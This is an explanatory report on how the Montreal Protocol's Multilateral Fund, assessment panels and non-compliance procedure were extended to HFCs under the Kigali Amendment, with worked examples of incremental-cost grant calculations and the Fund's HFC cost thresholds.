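# How the Montreal Protocol's fund, expert panel and compliance procedure were reused for HFCs, and what comparable bodies exist for AI

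## The ozone treaty, HFCs and the three standing bodies

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty that limits how much its members may make and use of certain industrial chemicals. The first list covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons, which destroy the high-altitude ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. In October 2016, at a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, the members added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are used mainly as refrigerants and do not harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Under the Kigali Amendment, governments used the Protocol's existing fund for developing countries, expert panels and procedure for countries that miss their limits to deal with HFCs, rather than setting up a new institution.

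### From CFCs to HFCs

Scientists warned in the early 1970s that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. The first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, committed governments to monitoring, research and data exchange but did not require any cuts. The Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later. It took effect in January 1989 and now has 198 parties, including every state. This chronology comes from *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026), a report by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks.

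Makers of refrigerators, air conditioners and foams then needed other gases. Many turned to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also deplete ozone but far more weakly. The Protocol's annexes list each gas's ozone-depleting potential, a score for damage per tonne: 1.0 for CFC-12, a standard refrigerant of the time, and 0.055 for HCFC-22. In 1992 the parties added HCFCs to the list of controlled gases. The current timetable ends their use in 2020 for developed countries and 2030 for developing ones, apart from small allowances mostly for servicing old equipment. HFCs contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, so they became the next substitute. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, according to *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The Secretariat attributes this growth mainly to the Protocol's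 own phase-outs and the steady rise in the number of cooling appliances.

HFCs warm the climate when they escape into the air. Chemists compare greenhouse gases by global warming potential, the warming that a tonne of gas causes over a set period, usually 100 years, relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. Multiplying a quantity of gas by its global warming potential gives its CO2-equivalent. The Protocol's value for HFC-134a, common in car air conditioning, is 1,430, so one tonne counts as 1,430 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. The value is 124 for HFC-152a and 14,800 for HFC-23, which is largely a by-product of making other gases.

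Per tonne, replacing CFCs with HFCs often reduced the warming effect, since CFC-12 has a global warming potential of 10,900. The later switch from HCFCs to HFCs was less favourable. Many air conditioners went from HCFC-22, at 1,810, to an equal blend of HFC-32 and HFC-125, at about 2,090. The larger concern was the volume of HFCs. The Secretariat cites a projection that, without controls, HFC emissions would have risen from 1.45 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050.

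Estimates of the Amendment's effect use growth of that kind as their baseline, so they depend on how much cooling equipment forecasters expected the world to buy. Governments and newspapers usually cite the top of the range, up to 0.5°C of warming avoided by 2100. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) gives the full range, 0.3 to 0.5°C, from the 2022 scientific assessment. The effect by mid-century is smaller, about 0.1°C according to the Secretariat.

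### Counting gas at the factory and the border

The Protocol limits supply. The consolidated treaty text, the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), defines production as the amount a country makes, minus what it destroys by approved methods and what it uses up entirely as raw material (feedstock) for other chemicals. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A tonne that a dealer imports and stores therefore counts as consumption that year, even if nobody uses it, but a tonne that leaks from an old refrigerator does not.

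For HFCs, each country does this calculation in CO2-equivalent. Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of HFC-134a (warming value 1,430), exports 40 of them and imports 20 tonnes of HFC-32 (warming value 675). Its consumption is 60 × 1,430 plus 20 × 675, or 99,300 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. If the country could replace the 60 tonnes of HFC-134a with the same amount of HFC-152a (warming value 124), it would still consume 80 tonnes of gas, but its total would fall to 20,940 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. A government can therefore meet its limit by using less gas or by using gases with lower warming values, and it can choose which industries change first.

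The climate treaties, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and the Paris Agreement, instead focus on emissions. That suits HFCs badly, because the gas sits in millions of machines and escapes over years through slow leaks, careless servicing and scrapping, where officials cannot measure it. Production and trade are easier to monitor, since there are relatively few chemical plants and customs officers already inspect cargo. The Secretariat adds that substitutes existed for many uses of HFCs, though not all, so a shrinking supply would push buyers towards products they could get.

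A cap on the supply of new gas does nothing about the gas already inside equipment, which will keep leaking for as long as the equipment lasts. The definition of a controlled substance also excludes gas inside a finished product, so the refrigerant in an imported air conditioner counts against the country that filled it, not the country that imports it. The exclusion for feedstock also looks less safe than it once did. The International Ozone Commission notes that HFCs, HCFCs and some CFCs used as feedstock are reaching the air in larger amounts than scientists expected.

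Factories generate HFC-23 while making something else, so a limit on sales would miss most of it. The Amendment's only true emissions control therefore applies to this gas. From 2020, any party that manufactures HCFCs or HFCs must destroy the HFC-23 from each plant "to the extent practicable", by a method the parties have approved, and must report each plant's emissions.

### Two groups of countries

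Article 5 of the Protocol sets special terms for developing countries. A developing country qualified if its annual consumption of the original CFCs and halons was below 0.3 kilograms per person when the treaty took effect for it, or at any later time before 1999. Article 5 parties could delay the early controls by ten years and can draw on the Protocol's fund. The other parties, in practice the developed countries, face earlier deadlines and pay into the fund.

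For HFCs, the negotiators kept this division and, by a decision of the parties, split the developing countries into two groups. Most took an earlier schedule, and a smaller group, including India, took one that starts four years later.

| Group | Years that set the HFC baseline | First limit | Final cut from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 2011–2013 | 10% cut from 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
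| Most Article 5 parties | 2020–2022 | Freeze from 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| Other Article 5 parties | 2024–2026 | Freeze from 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

A few developed parties start slightly more slowly, with a 5 per cent cut from 2020, but reach the same end point in 2036. No HFC schedule goes to zero, so officials call it a phase-down rather than a phase-out, the term they use for CFCs.

A country measures its cuts from a baseline, which is its average HFC consumption in the listed years plus a share of its old HCFC baseline. The share is 15 per cent for most developed countries and 65 per cent for developing ones. The addition leaves room for factories and appliances that had yet to give up HCFCs. It also makes the early limits looser than they look, because a country whose HFC use is well below its baseline can keep increasing that use for some years under a "freeze".

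Both sets of baseline years for developing countries fall after the 2016 agreement, so a government that bought more HFCs in those years would get a permanently higher allowance. One set, 2020–2022, also overlapped with COVID-19, and in 2023 the parties had to make a decision about the pandemic's effect on certain countries' baselines.

### Amendments and adjustments

The parties can change the rules in two ways, and the difference between them explains much of how the Protocol has grown. An adjustment can change the speed or depth of cuts to a substance already on the list, or the substance's score for ozone depletion or warming. The parties adopt adjustments at their yearly conference, the Meeting of the Parties, after six months' notice. They must first try to reach consensus. If they can't reach it, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as they include a majority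 of the Article 5 parties and a majority of the others. The adjustment then binds every party, including any that voted against it, normally six months after the official notice goes out. In July 2026 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that a vote on any matter would be the first under the Protocol.

Adding a new substance takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The 1992 Copenhagen meeting adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments tightened existing schedules and bound all parties from 22 September 1993, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The new controls on HCFCs had to wait for national ratifications.

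The Montreal Protocol did not list HFCs, so covering them required an amendment, and some states disputed whether an ozone treaty could cover gases that do not deplete ozone. The Secretariat finds the legal basis in the Vienna Convention, whose duty to protect people and the environment extends to changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer. The official text, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), keeps HFCs within the scope of governments' commitments under the climate convention and its Kyoto Protocol.

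The Amendment needed twenty ratifications and took effect on 1 January 2019, a little over two years after its adoption and almost ten after the Federated States of Micronesia and Mauritius first proposed controls on HFCs. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The other 22, including Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Qatar and Ukraine, have no HFC limits under the Protocol. From 2033, parties must stop trading HFCs with states that have not accepted the controls, unless a Meeting of the Parties finds that a state is complying anyway.

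A state that ratifies Kigali accepts the schedule in the table and also agrees that the other parties can later tighten its HFC limits by adjustment, without new approval from its parliament. The parties can change the warming values in the same way, which would alter every country's total even if production stayed the same.

### The three bodies

The oldest of the three is the system of expert panels, which governments began to build before the treaty was in force. Under Article 6, the parties must review their controls at least every four years on the basis of scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and must convene experts beforehand. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), a working group set up four panels at The Hague on 17–18 October 1988. The first Meeting of the Parties approved them in Helsinki in May 1989. The Ozone Secretariat's *Assessment Panel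 Overview* dates the merger of the technical and economic panels to 1990. The merged body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (the Panel), tells the parties which alternatives exist, where they work and what they cost. The other two are the Scientific Assessment Panel, which reports on the ozone layer and the gases that affect it, and the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel. The parties must base both adjustments and additions to the list on the panels' Article 6 assessments. The drafters at Kigali brought HFCs into that review by changing a single cross-reference in Article 6.

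The second Meeting of the Parties, held in London in June 1990, established the Multilateral Fund. The same meeting added new chemicals to the controlled list, which made membership more expensive for developing countries. Developed countries pay into the Fund according to the UN's scale of assessments, and the money is supposed to come on top of their other aid. The Fund covers developing countries' agreed incremental costs, meaning the extra cost of switching to a permitted technology. An Executive Committee, with balanced membership from the two groups of countries, sets the Fund's detailed policies and oversees spending, while agencies such as the World Bank and the UN Development Programme help carry out the work. Extending the Fund to HFCs also took little legal text. The drafters added the new HFC article to the list of controls whose costs the Fund must meet, and barred payment for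 any cost that another funding source already covers.

The non-compliance procedure took longest to settle. The 1987 text required the parties to approve one at their first meeting but left its content open. They adopted the procedure at their fourth meeting, in Copenhagen in 1992, along with an Implementation Committee, a small group of member states that examines possible breaches and recommends to the Meeting of the Parties how to bring a country in breach back within its limits. Article 8 covers the Protocol's provisions in general, so HFCs came under it in 2016 without a change to the article. The procedure is also tied to the Fund, because a developing country may notify the Secretariat if it has taken all practicable steps and still cannot meet its limits because money or technology did not arrive as promised. No one may then invoke the procedure against it until the next Meeting of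 the Parties has considered the case. Since Kigali, that protection has extended to the HFC limits.

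## How the Multilateral Fund decides what to pay

Under UNEP's *Article 10*, the Multilateral Fund must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries' compliance. An incremental cost is the difference between the cost of switching away from controlled substances and the cost of carrying on as before. If a refrigerator maker was already going to replace a worn-out pump next year, the pump is not an incremental cost. Most of the Fund's rules are for estimating this difference for a factory, industry or country, since only one of the two will actually happen.

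### Why donors agreed to pay the extra cost and no more

The 1987 Protocol gave developing countries more time to comply but no money. China and India, which had large chemical industries, refused to sign on those terms. They argued that the rich countries had done most of the damage and should pay more to repair it, as Tieszen recounts in *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund* (2010), a master's report in economics. Early estimates of the aid needed were $1.4 billion for China and almost $2 billion for India.

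Not all donors accepted that they owed new money. According to UNEP's record of the 1990 talks, one delegation backed a mechanism inside the World Bank that would draw on the Bank's existing resources. Nobody knew the total cost either. Brazil, China, Egypt and India were still studying their incremental costs, and the chairman thought the results too preliminary to add much to the estimate.

Promising to cover extra costs let donors commit before anyone knew the price. It tied the money to cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, which would benefit donors too, and excluded ordinary industrial investment and general development aid. The word "agreed" protected donors from an open-ended bill, because a government could not simply submit its expenses. Under Article 10, the arrangement is also "without prejudice to any future arrangements" on other environmental issues, so a donor could pay for ozone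 without accepting a similar duty on climate.

Developing countries got the word "all", so the text does not require recipients to contribute a fixed share of the costs that both sides accept as incremental. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990), written a month before the London meeting, already used this wording in a proposal for an interim mechanism from 1991 to 1993. China and India then made their ratification conditional on a larger interim fund, and donors raised it from $160 million to $240 million.

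### Who sits on the Executive Committee and how it votes

Article 10 makes the Executive Committee responsible for agreeing what the Fund pays. According to UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*, it has fourteen members, seven from each of the Protocol's two groups of countries. Each group picks its own members, and the Meeting of the Parties endorses them for one calendar year. Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean each have two of the seven developing-country seats. The seventh rotates among those three regions and the region of Eastern Europe and Central Asia. The chair alternates every year between the two groups.

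In UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/19* of November 2025, the parties endorsed Brazil, Cameroon, Cuba, India, Kuwait, Lesotho and Mexico as the developing-country members, so Latin America and the Caribbean currently holds the rotating seat. The developed-country members include Australia, France, Japan and Kazakhstan.

The Committee tries to reach consensus first. If that fails, it votes under the rule that the parties use for adjustments, which requires two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of each group. When all fourteen members vote, a decision needs ten votes, including at least four from the seven donors and four from the seven developing countries. Any four members of either group can therefore block a decision, as can any five members from across the two.

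This gave recipients an unusual amount of power. At the World Bank, votes depend largely on how much capital each member has subscribed. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, a 1999 journal article, describes the equal voting as "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations". Donors can still block any grant, and the parties as a whole decide how much money the Fund has.

### One grant from plan to payment

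In a developing country, the owner of a factory that makes refrigerators with a controlled gas does not apply to the Fund directly. The government first draws up a national plan, which sets out who uses the controlled chemicals, how much they use, and how the country intends to cut that use. A small office inside a ministry, the national ozone unit, usually does this work, and the Fund pays for much of it. According to *The Montreal Protocol Partnerships* (2005), 131 countries had such an office by the mid-2000s.

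Plans for HCFCs come in stages. In 2016 the Executive Committee repeated that a request for money to prepare a stage must cover the whole stage, including every activity and every agency involved, according to UNEP's record of the Committee's report to that year's Meeting of the Parties. This makes it harder for a country to present its simplest factories first and leave the difficult ones for later.

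The government then works with one of four implementing agencies: the UN Development Programme (UNDP), UNEP, the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) or the World Bank. A donor country can also run a project itself and count the cost, up to a limit, towards its contribution. Under the Fund's terms of reference (UNEP's *Annex IX*), the agencies work within the country's programme and under the Committee's guidance, and each signs an agreement with the Committee. The agency's engineers look at the production line, identify a replacement technology and estimate what the change will cost.

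The proposal next goes to the Fund's secretariat in Montreal. The secretariat answers to the Executive Committee, which nominates a chief officer for the head of UNEP to appoint. Its staff check whether each item is eligible, compare the prices with earlier projects and negotiate the total with the agency. Much of the bargaining therefore happens before the Committee meets, so members can concentrate on the cases still in dispute.

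The Committee's terms of reference require it to approve projects whose agreed incremental costs exceed $500,000. For smaller projects, they mention only its power to review a complaint from a country that disagrees with a funding decision. In practice, the Committee reviews and approves "every dollar", according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The same page gives running totals of $4.5 billion and 10,584 projects, an average of about $425,000 each, so a great many projects would be outside the Committee's direct control if it approved only those above $500,000. At its 98th meeting, in July 2026, the Committee approved activities worth $111.3 million for 93 countries, plus one regional and one global programme, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

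Once a multi-year plan is approved, the Fund pays for it in instalments, called tranches. The government and the Committee sign an agreement that lists the country's maximum consumption for each year and the amount of each tranche. To get the next tranche, the country reports on how it used the last one and usually supplies an independent check that its consumption stayed within the limit. If it went over, the Committee can reduce the payment. A grant for a single factory is simpler, because the evidence is a converted production line and the removal or destruction of the old equipment.

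The last step is getting the money to the firm. Under the World Bank's *Ozone Projects Trust Fund Grant Agreement* with one recipient government, for example, the government sets up a project implementation unit, each firm prepares its own sub-project, and the unit signs a contract with the firm. Under Article 10 of the Montreal Protocol, the Fund spends money in a country only with that country's consent.

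### What counts as an extra cost

Incremental capital cost is the one-off expense of converting a plant, including new machines, changes to old ones, retraining, patents and designs. Incremental operating cost is the extra expense of running the converted plant, such as when the new gas costs more per kilogram. UNEP's *Annex VIII*, the parties' list of costs that the Fund may cover, includes both but allows operating costs only for a transition period. Without that limit, the Fund would subsidise the firm's raw materials indefinitely.

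Annex VIII also contains principles for limiting costs. The Fund should choose the cheapest effective option, taking the country's industrial strategy into account, and check that proposals don't count any item twice. It should also take account of savings from the change, so a new compressor that uses less electricity or a cheaper gas reduces the grant. The list covers closing a factory early as well as converting it, but refers to cut-off dates, which remove the incentive to build a new plant in order to be paid for closing it.

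The list is only indicative, and the Committee has applied it selectively. Annex VIII includes research and development, for example, but according to *The Multilateral Fund*, a set of slides on the Fund's operation, the Committee did not fund it for manufacturers because its guidelines require proven technologies. The list also provides for converting factories that produce the chemicals, but the Committee based its payments for these factories on closure.

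Three further rules turn a list of eligible items into a grant.

- **Upgrades.** The Fund pays for a plant equivalent to the old one. If the owner takes the chance to add capacity or buy a more automated line, the owner pays for the improvement.
- **Cost-effectiveness threshold.** This is the most that the Fund will normally pay for each kilogram of annual use that a project eliminates. The Committee sets different thresholds for different industries, since replacing the gas in a refrigerator costs more than replacing it in an aerosol can.
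- **Foreign ownership.** If a company from a developed country owns part of the plant, the Fund leaves out that share of the cost. Otherwise donors would be paying their own multinationals to comply.

The Committee makes a similar subtraction for goods that a firm sells to developed countries. UNEP's record of the Committee's 2010 report to the parties covers how to calculate the share. HFC projects also have thresholds, which the parties told the Committee to develop within two years of the Kigali Amendment, according to UNEP.

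An invented case shows how the rules fit together. A plant uses 100 tonnes of a controlled gas a year, and a foreign company owns a quarter of it. Conversion will cost $1,000,000, but $200,000 of that pays for extra capacity. The new gas costs $1 a kilogram more than the old one, and the Fund agrees to cover the difference for one year, which adds $100,000. The threshold for this industry is $8 per kilogram.

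| Step | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Full capital cost | | $1,000,000 |
| Take off the upgrade | $1,000,000 − $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Add the extra operating cost | $800,000 + $100,000 | $900,000 |
| Compare with the threshold | $900,000 ÷ 100,000 kg = $9 per kg | Too high |
| Reduce to the threshold | $8 × 100,000 kg | $800,000 |
| Take off the foreign-owned quarter | $800,000 × 0.75 | $600,000 |

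The owners have to pay the other $500,000 of the $1.1 million total. If the new gas had instead been $1 per kilogram cheaper than the old one, the operating cost would have been minus $100,000 and the eligible cost $700,000, or $7 per kilogram. The threshold would then have had no effect, and the grant would have been $525,000.

The order of the last two steps can change the grant. The example applies the threshold first. If the Fund deducted the foreign share first, $675,000 would remain, or $6.75 for each of the plant's 100,000 kilograms. The threshold would then not apply, and the firm would get $75,000 more. Both orders give the same result if the Fund counts only the locally owned 75,000 kilograms, because $675,000 is then $9 per kilogram and the threshold reduces it to $600,000. Annex VIII contains no threshold, ownership deduction or order of calculation, so all three are left to the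 Committee's guidelines.

### Arguments over the results

By the end of 2004, the Fund's completed projects had eliminated 152,145 tonnes of consumption and more than 63,240 tonnes of production of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by ozone-depleting potential, according to *The Montreal Protocol Partnerships*. These totals don't measure how much the funded factories would have cut without a grant, which is the main point on which critics and defenders of the Fund disagree.

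China provides the best evidence that the money mattered. Its ministries had decided before the London meeting that the country would not join without financial and technical help, and it joined after the Fund was created. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, conclude that the Fund played a key role in ratification and compliance. They also found that China wanted to look like a responsible country and that the agency in charge of the work wanted a larger remit. The refusal to sign is not proof on its own, because a government that hopes for aid has reason to exaggerate its need. But India took the same position, and both countries changed course at the same time.

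Some firms probably received money for changes they would have made anyway. The Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it, and Tieszen notes that China could not have exported products containing the banned chemicals to members. An exporter of refrigerators therefore had to convert whether or not anyone paid. Tieszen also reports that the Fund's projects produced profits for participating firms, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Fund was covering a loss.

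The rules partly address this objection by deducting savings and foreign ownership. A later profit also doesn't prove that the firm would have converted without a grant, since it may have lacked credit or known little about the new process. Annex VIII describes the funding as an incentive for early adoption, so what matters is how much sooner a factory converted because of the grant. If the invented plant would have converted on its own five years later, the $600,000 grant prevents the use of 500 tonnes, at $1.20 a kilogram. If it would have converted one year later, the same grant prevents the use of 100 tonnes, at $6 a kilogram. The threshold doesn't distinguish between the two cases, because it is based on annual use and doesn't account for timing.

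Costs can also be disputed because the firm knows its own accounts better than the secretariat does and gains from a high estimate. Even honest estimates can be unreliable when a technology is new. The Committee's 2016 report has a heading on uncertainty over incremental operating costs in the foam industry, which came up while it was reviewing countries' plans for HCFCs. Developing countries also feared that patents on newer gases would restrict their access or raise the cost of switching, according to IGSD (2014), the Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development, an advocacy group that supported action on HFCs. Annex VIII allows the Fund to pay for patents, designs and extra royalties, which deals with the price, but the Fund can't make a patent holder grant a licence.

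Thresholds limit these disputes because costs above the threshold don't affect the payment, but they work badly for small users. Some costs, such as a safety system for flammable gas, barely fall with the size of the plant. A workshop that uses 5 tonnes a year and needs $200,000 to convert would cost the Fund $40 a kilogram. With a threshold of $8 a kilogram, it would receive only $40,000. In 2007 the parties asked the Committee to give priority to cost-effective projects and particular attention to countries with low consumption, two instructions that often conflict.

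Large users had the opposite experience. By July 2009 China had received $851 million, a third of all the money the Fund had paid out, according to Tieszen. It accounted for about 59 per cent of the tonnage approved for phase-out in the main recipient countries, at a little over $3 per kilogram. Phase-out in the other countries cost two to three times as much on average. Much of China's total came from closing chemical production, so the comparison isn't like for like, but the lower cost does explain why a fund that looked for cheap reductions sent so much of its money to one country.

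Paying one factory to stop using CFCs also did not necessarily reduce the country's total, because a competitor could buy the gas that the factory no longer needed. In China, the Committee moved to agreements that covered whole industries. According to *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol*, an article in the *Journal of Environment and Development*, this worked far better than the project-by-project approach because it closed major loopholes, and it led to China's success in meeting its targets. The finding concerns one very large country with a government capable of controlling an industry, so it may not carry over to smaller ones.

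Agreements for whole industries also reduced delays. The Committee meets two or three times a year, so a proposal that misses one meeting, or goes back for a new estimate, can wait four to six months. During a four-month wait, the invented plant would use another 33 tonnes. Under an industry-wide agreement, the Committee decides once on the total, and the government can then choose which factories to convert first without returning to Montreal for each. The Committee gives up some control over individual prices, but pays only as the national total comes down.

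A 1995 evaluation of the Fund by COWI, a Danish consultancy, produced a list of 21 actions. Kelly (2004) included the list in *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, a study for the World Bank's evaluation department. The study was therefore written for an institution that the Fund pays to carry out projects, although the department reports to the Bank's board rather than to its managers. Tieszen attributes most of the Fund's shortcomings to its being the first of its kind. That is a fair explanation for the early quarrels over eligible costs, but a less convincing one for payments to firms that would have changed anyway, since any fund that pays for extra costs has to guess what a firm would have done without the money.

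## Extending the Fund to HFCs

Governments were negotiating funding for HFCs before they agreed to limit the gases. In July 2016, three months before the Kigali meeting, negotiators in Vienna agreed on possible funding solutions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Two undated Ozone Secretariat lists from before the Amendment indicate what developing countries could expect. Under *Solutions on challenges regarding funding issues and flexibility in implementation*, the parties would revise the Fund's procedures, criteria and guidelines within one year of adopting an amendment. *Indicative list of subjects* has the same deadline for guidelines on financing the phase-down, including cost-effectiveness thresholds.

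At Kigali, the parties instead gave the Executive Committee two years to write the guidelines. They set this deadline in decision XXVIII/2, which accompanies the Amendment and contains most of its funding terms. The Committee also had to show its draft to all the parties before finalising it. The Committee took eight years to finish the guidelines.

### What the parties promised

Developed countries made a general promise to provide "sufficient additional financial resources" to cover the costs of developing countries' HFC obligations. The rest of the funding text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2*, mostly covers which costs and factories qualify.

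Developing countries can choose which HFCs to cut first, which industries to start with and which technologies to adopt. The Committee's chair must report to the parties any case where the Committee's discussions changed a country's strategy or choice of technology.

This freedom has limits, as Nigeria found in 2026. Its plan included a study of whether the country could make its own hydrocarbon refrigerants, such as propane. The Fund's secretariat noted that only the rules for chemical producers covered such costs, and that Nigeria had no HFC or HCFC production in its baseline. Nigeria's plan then went forward without the study. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, argues that this approach supports only countries that once made harmful gases and leaves the others dependent on imports (EIA 2026). But the secretariat's view is consistent with the idea of incremental cost,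 because a country with no chemical plant has nothing to convert.

The parties also decided which factories were too new to qualify for grants. The cut-off is the first day of a country's baseline period, which is 1 January 2020 for countries with baseline years of 2020–2022 and 1 January 2024 for those with baseline years of 2024–2026. If a factory in the first group of countries opened in 2021, the HFCs it bought raised its country's future allowance, but its owner can't get a grant to convert it. Because the parties announced the dates more than three and seven years ahead, a firm could still build an HFC plant after Kigali and qualify.

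Second conversions were a bigger concern for many recipients. Factories that had already replaced CFCs or HCFCs with HFCs, some with the Fund's own grants, now had to change again. The parties agreed to make these firms eligible for grants on the same terms as firms that had never received one. The same applies to firms that switched to high-warming HFCs after Kigali under HCFC plans the Committee had already approved, and to firms that made this switch at their own expense before 2025.

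In the earlier list of solutions, this last concession ran until the HFC freeze. Given the freeze dates the parties adopted, the fixed limit of 2025 gave most developing countries one more year of the concession, but gave India's group three fewer.

A firm that uses a grant to switch to an HFC with a lower warming value, because nothing better is available, can also get a later grant to stop using that gas if its country needs the change to meet its final limit. Donors may therefore pay to convert the same production line two or three times. Without these rules, the firms that complied earliest would have had to pay for the next change themselves.

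The list of eligible costs is also more generous than the Fund's earlier practice. It includes research to adapt low-warming alternatives, which the Committee had not funded for manufacturers in the CFC period, and safe handling of flammable or toxic replacements. For chemical producers, it covers lost profits, compensation for workers and dismantling plants, but also conversion to low-warming products and control of HFC-23 emissions. For servicing (repairing and refilling existing equipment), it covers technician training and certification, tools, customs training, and gas recovery and recycling.

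The parties made weaker commitments on energy efficiency and disposal. They told the Committee to develop cost guidance on maintaining or improving the energy efficiency of replacement equipment, but to take account of other institutions working on the subject. In paragraph 24, they asked it only to "consider" funding the management of stockpiles of used or unwanted gases, including their destruction. Thirty-four hot countries can claim an exemption for certain types of air conditioner, and under the decision the Fund won't pay to replace any gas while a country is using the exemption for it.

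### Why two years became eight

At its 80th meeting in November 2017, the Multilateral Fund's Committee began by copying several passages that the parties had already written into a draft template, including the eligible costs for production and servicing (*Decision 80/76*). It listed the unresolved matters separately and asked the secretariat for a study of the servicing industry.

By June 2018 the Executive Committee had made little headway with the list. In the Multilateral Fund's *Decision 81/67* (2018), it put off safety, disposal and energy efficiency to the next meeting and asked for a paper on how to calculate the "starting point", the total consumption that the Fund would help a country eliminate. The two-year deadline passed in October 2018 without agreed guidelines.

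The parties looked at the draft at their 30th meeting later that year. They asked the Committee to carry on, report every year and show them the draft again before finalising it. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/4* contains no new deadline.

The remaining questions were mostly about prices and quantities, where any change would mean more money for recipients or a smaller bill for donors. Either group can block a decision, so neither could impose its numbers on the other. There was also little time pressure at first, because most developing countries' limits did not begin until 2024.

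The Committee agreed on the guidelines in decision 95/86, at its 95th meeting in Montreal on 4–8 December 2024 (Multilateral Fund, 2025). This was more than six years after the deadline and in the last month of the freeze's first year.

### What the Fund pays for a kilogram

The guidelines for the first stage of countries' plans set a threshold for each main manufacturing industry. They also set an allowance for incremental operating costs, which counts towards the threshold. The standard thresholds apply to firms that use more than 15 tonnes of HFCs a year in refrigeration and air conditioning, or more than 20 tonnes in polyurethane foam.

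| Industry | Threshold (US$ per kg) | Operating costs (US$ per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Household refrigerators | 13.76 | 5.75 |
| Commercial refrigeration | 16.50 | 5.50 |
| Home air conditioning | 13.60 | 7.60 |
| Commercial air conditioning | 15.00 | 7.90 |
| Polyurethane foam | 9.00 | 5.20 |
| Industrial and transport refrigeration, and all others | Case by case | Case by case |

Smaller firms can receive 32 per cent more per kilogram than the threshold in refrigeration and air conditioning, and 40 per cent more in foam. The extra money is meant for small independent workshops, so the Committee counts all of a firm's HFC use, not just that of the line it wants to convert. It also excludes from the refrigeration and air-conditioning category any firm that makes more than 40,000 units a year or is even partly owned by a multinational. A commercial refrigeration workshop that uses 5 tonnes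 of HFCs could get up to $108,900 towards a $200,000 conversion, compared with $40,000 under the $8 threshold in the earlier invented example.

For the smallest firms, which use less than 1.5 tonnes, the limit can reach two and a half times the threshold if the government puts them into a single project with all the industry's other remaining firms, keeps the project's average cost under a lower ceiling and agrees not to ask for more money for that industry.

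These prices are per kilogram of gas, although Kigali limits countries by CO2-equivalent. An air-conditioner maker that gives up the common blend of HFC-32 and HFC-125, with a warming value of about 2,090, has the same $13.60 threshold as one that gives up HFC-32 alone, at 675. At that maximum, the Fund would pay about $6.50 per tonne of CO2-equivalent for the blend and $20 for HFC-32. The per-kilogram price is closer to what a factory spends, since replacing a gas with three times the warming value doesn't triple the cost of a new production line. But it gives the Committee no automatic reason to choose projects with larger climate gains.

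In 2023, the Committee set separate funding levels for servicing in decision 92/37. Countries whose servicing industries used up to 360 tonnes of HFCs a year in the baseline period receive a fixed sum to achieve the first 10 per cent cut. The sum ranges from $135,000 for countries that used less than 15 tonnes to $360,000 for those that used between 300 and 360 tonnes. A country gets 20 per cent more if it commits to a 10 per cent cut from its actual average use in the baseline period, which is a stricter target than a 10 per cent cut from the official baseline.

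Larger countries can receive up to $5.10 per kilogram, and those above 25,000 tonnes negotiate individually. A country just over 360 tonnes could have received less than one just under, so the Committee lets such a country claim up to the $360,000 paid to the top small-country group.

In return, governments promise to reach the 10 per cent cut without asking for more money. The Committee will revisit the principles in 2028, and small countries are already trying to influence the outcome. UNEP's *Draft decision on review of hydrofluorocarbon phase-down cost guidelines* (2026) called for an early paper on how to fund countries with low and very low consumption in the next stage. Cuba submitted the draft to a working group in Bangkok that July.

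### The dispute over the starting point

A country's total funding depends on both the price per kilogram and the number of kilograms the Committee will pay for. The Committee tracks that number in a running account, which opens with a figure called the starting point, and deducts the consumption that each funded project eliminates. When nothing is left, the country has used up its entitlement. A high starting point could bring a country a great deal of money over the next two decades, at the donors' expense.

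One problem was the unit for measuring a country's remaining eligible consumption, which Decision XXVIII/2 refers to "in tonnage". Suppose a country's air-conditioner makers use 1,000 tonnes of a blend of HFC-32 and HFC-125, and the Fund pays them to switch to HFC-32 alone. If the Committee deducts 1,000 tonnes, the country may have no eligible consumption left, even though the factories still use an HFC and may have to convert again before the final limit in the 2040s.

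At its 96th meeting, in May 2025, the Committee chose tonnes of CO2-equivalent as the unit. It also agreed that when a funded conversion introduces an HFC with a lower warming value, that gas will remain eligible for a later grant if the country needs it to meet the final limit, regardless of how much is left in the account.

The level of the starting point is still unsettled. The Multilateral Fund's *96th meeting of the Executive Committee concludes successfully* (2025) reports agreement on a method for estimating the maximum consumption eligible for funding. The Committee will consider the level of the starting point at its last meeting of 2029, according to the fuller report to the parties.

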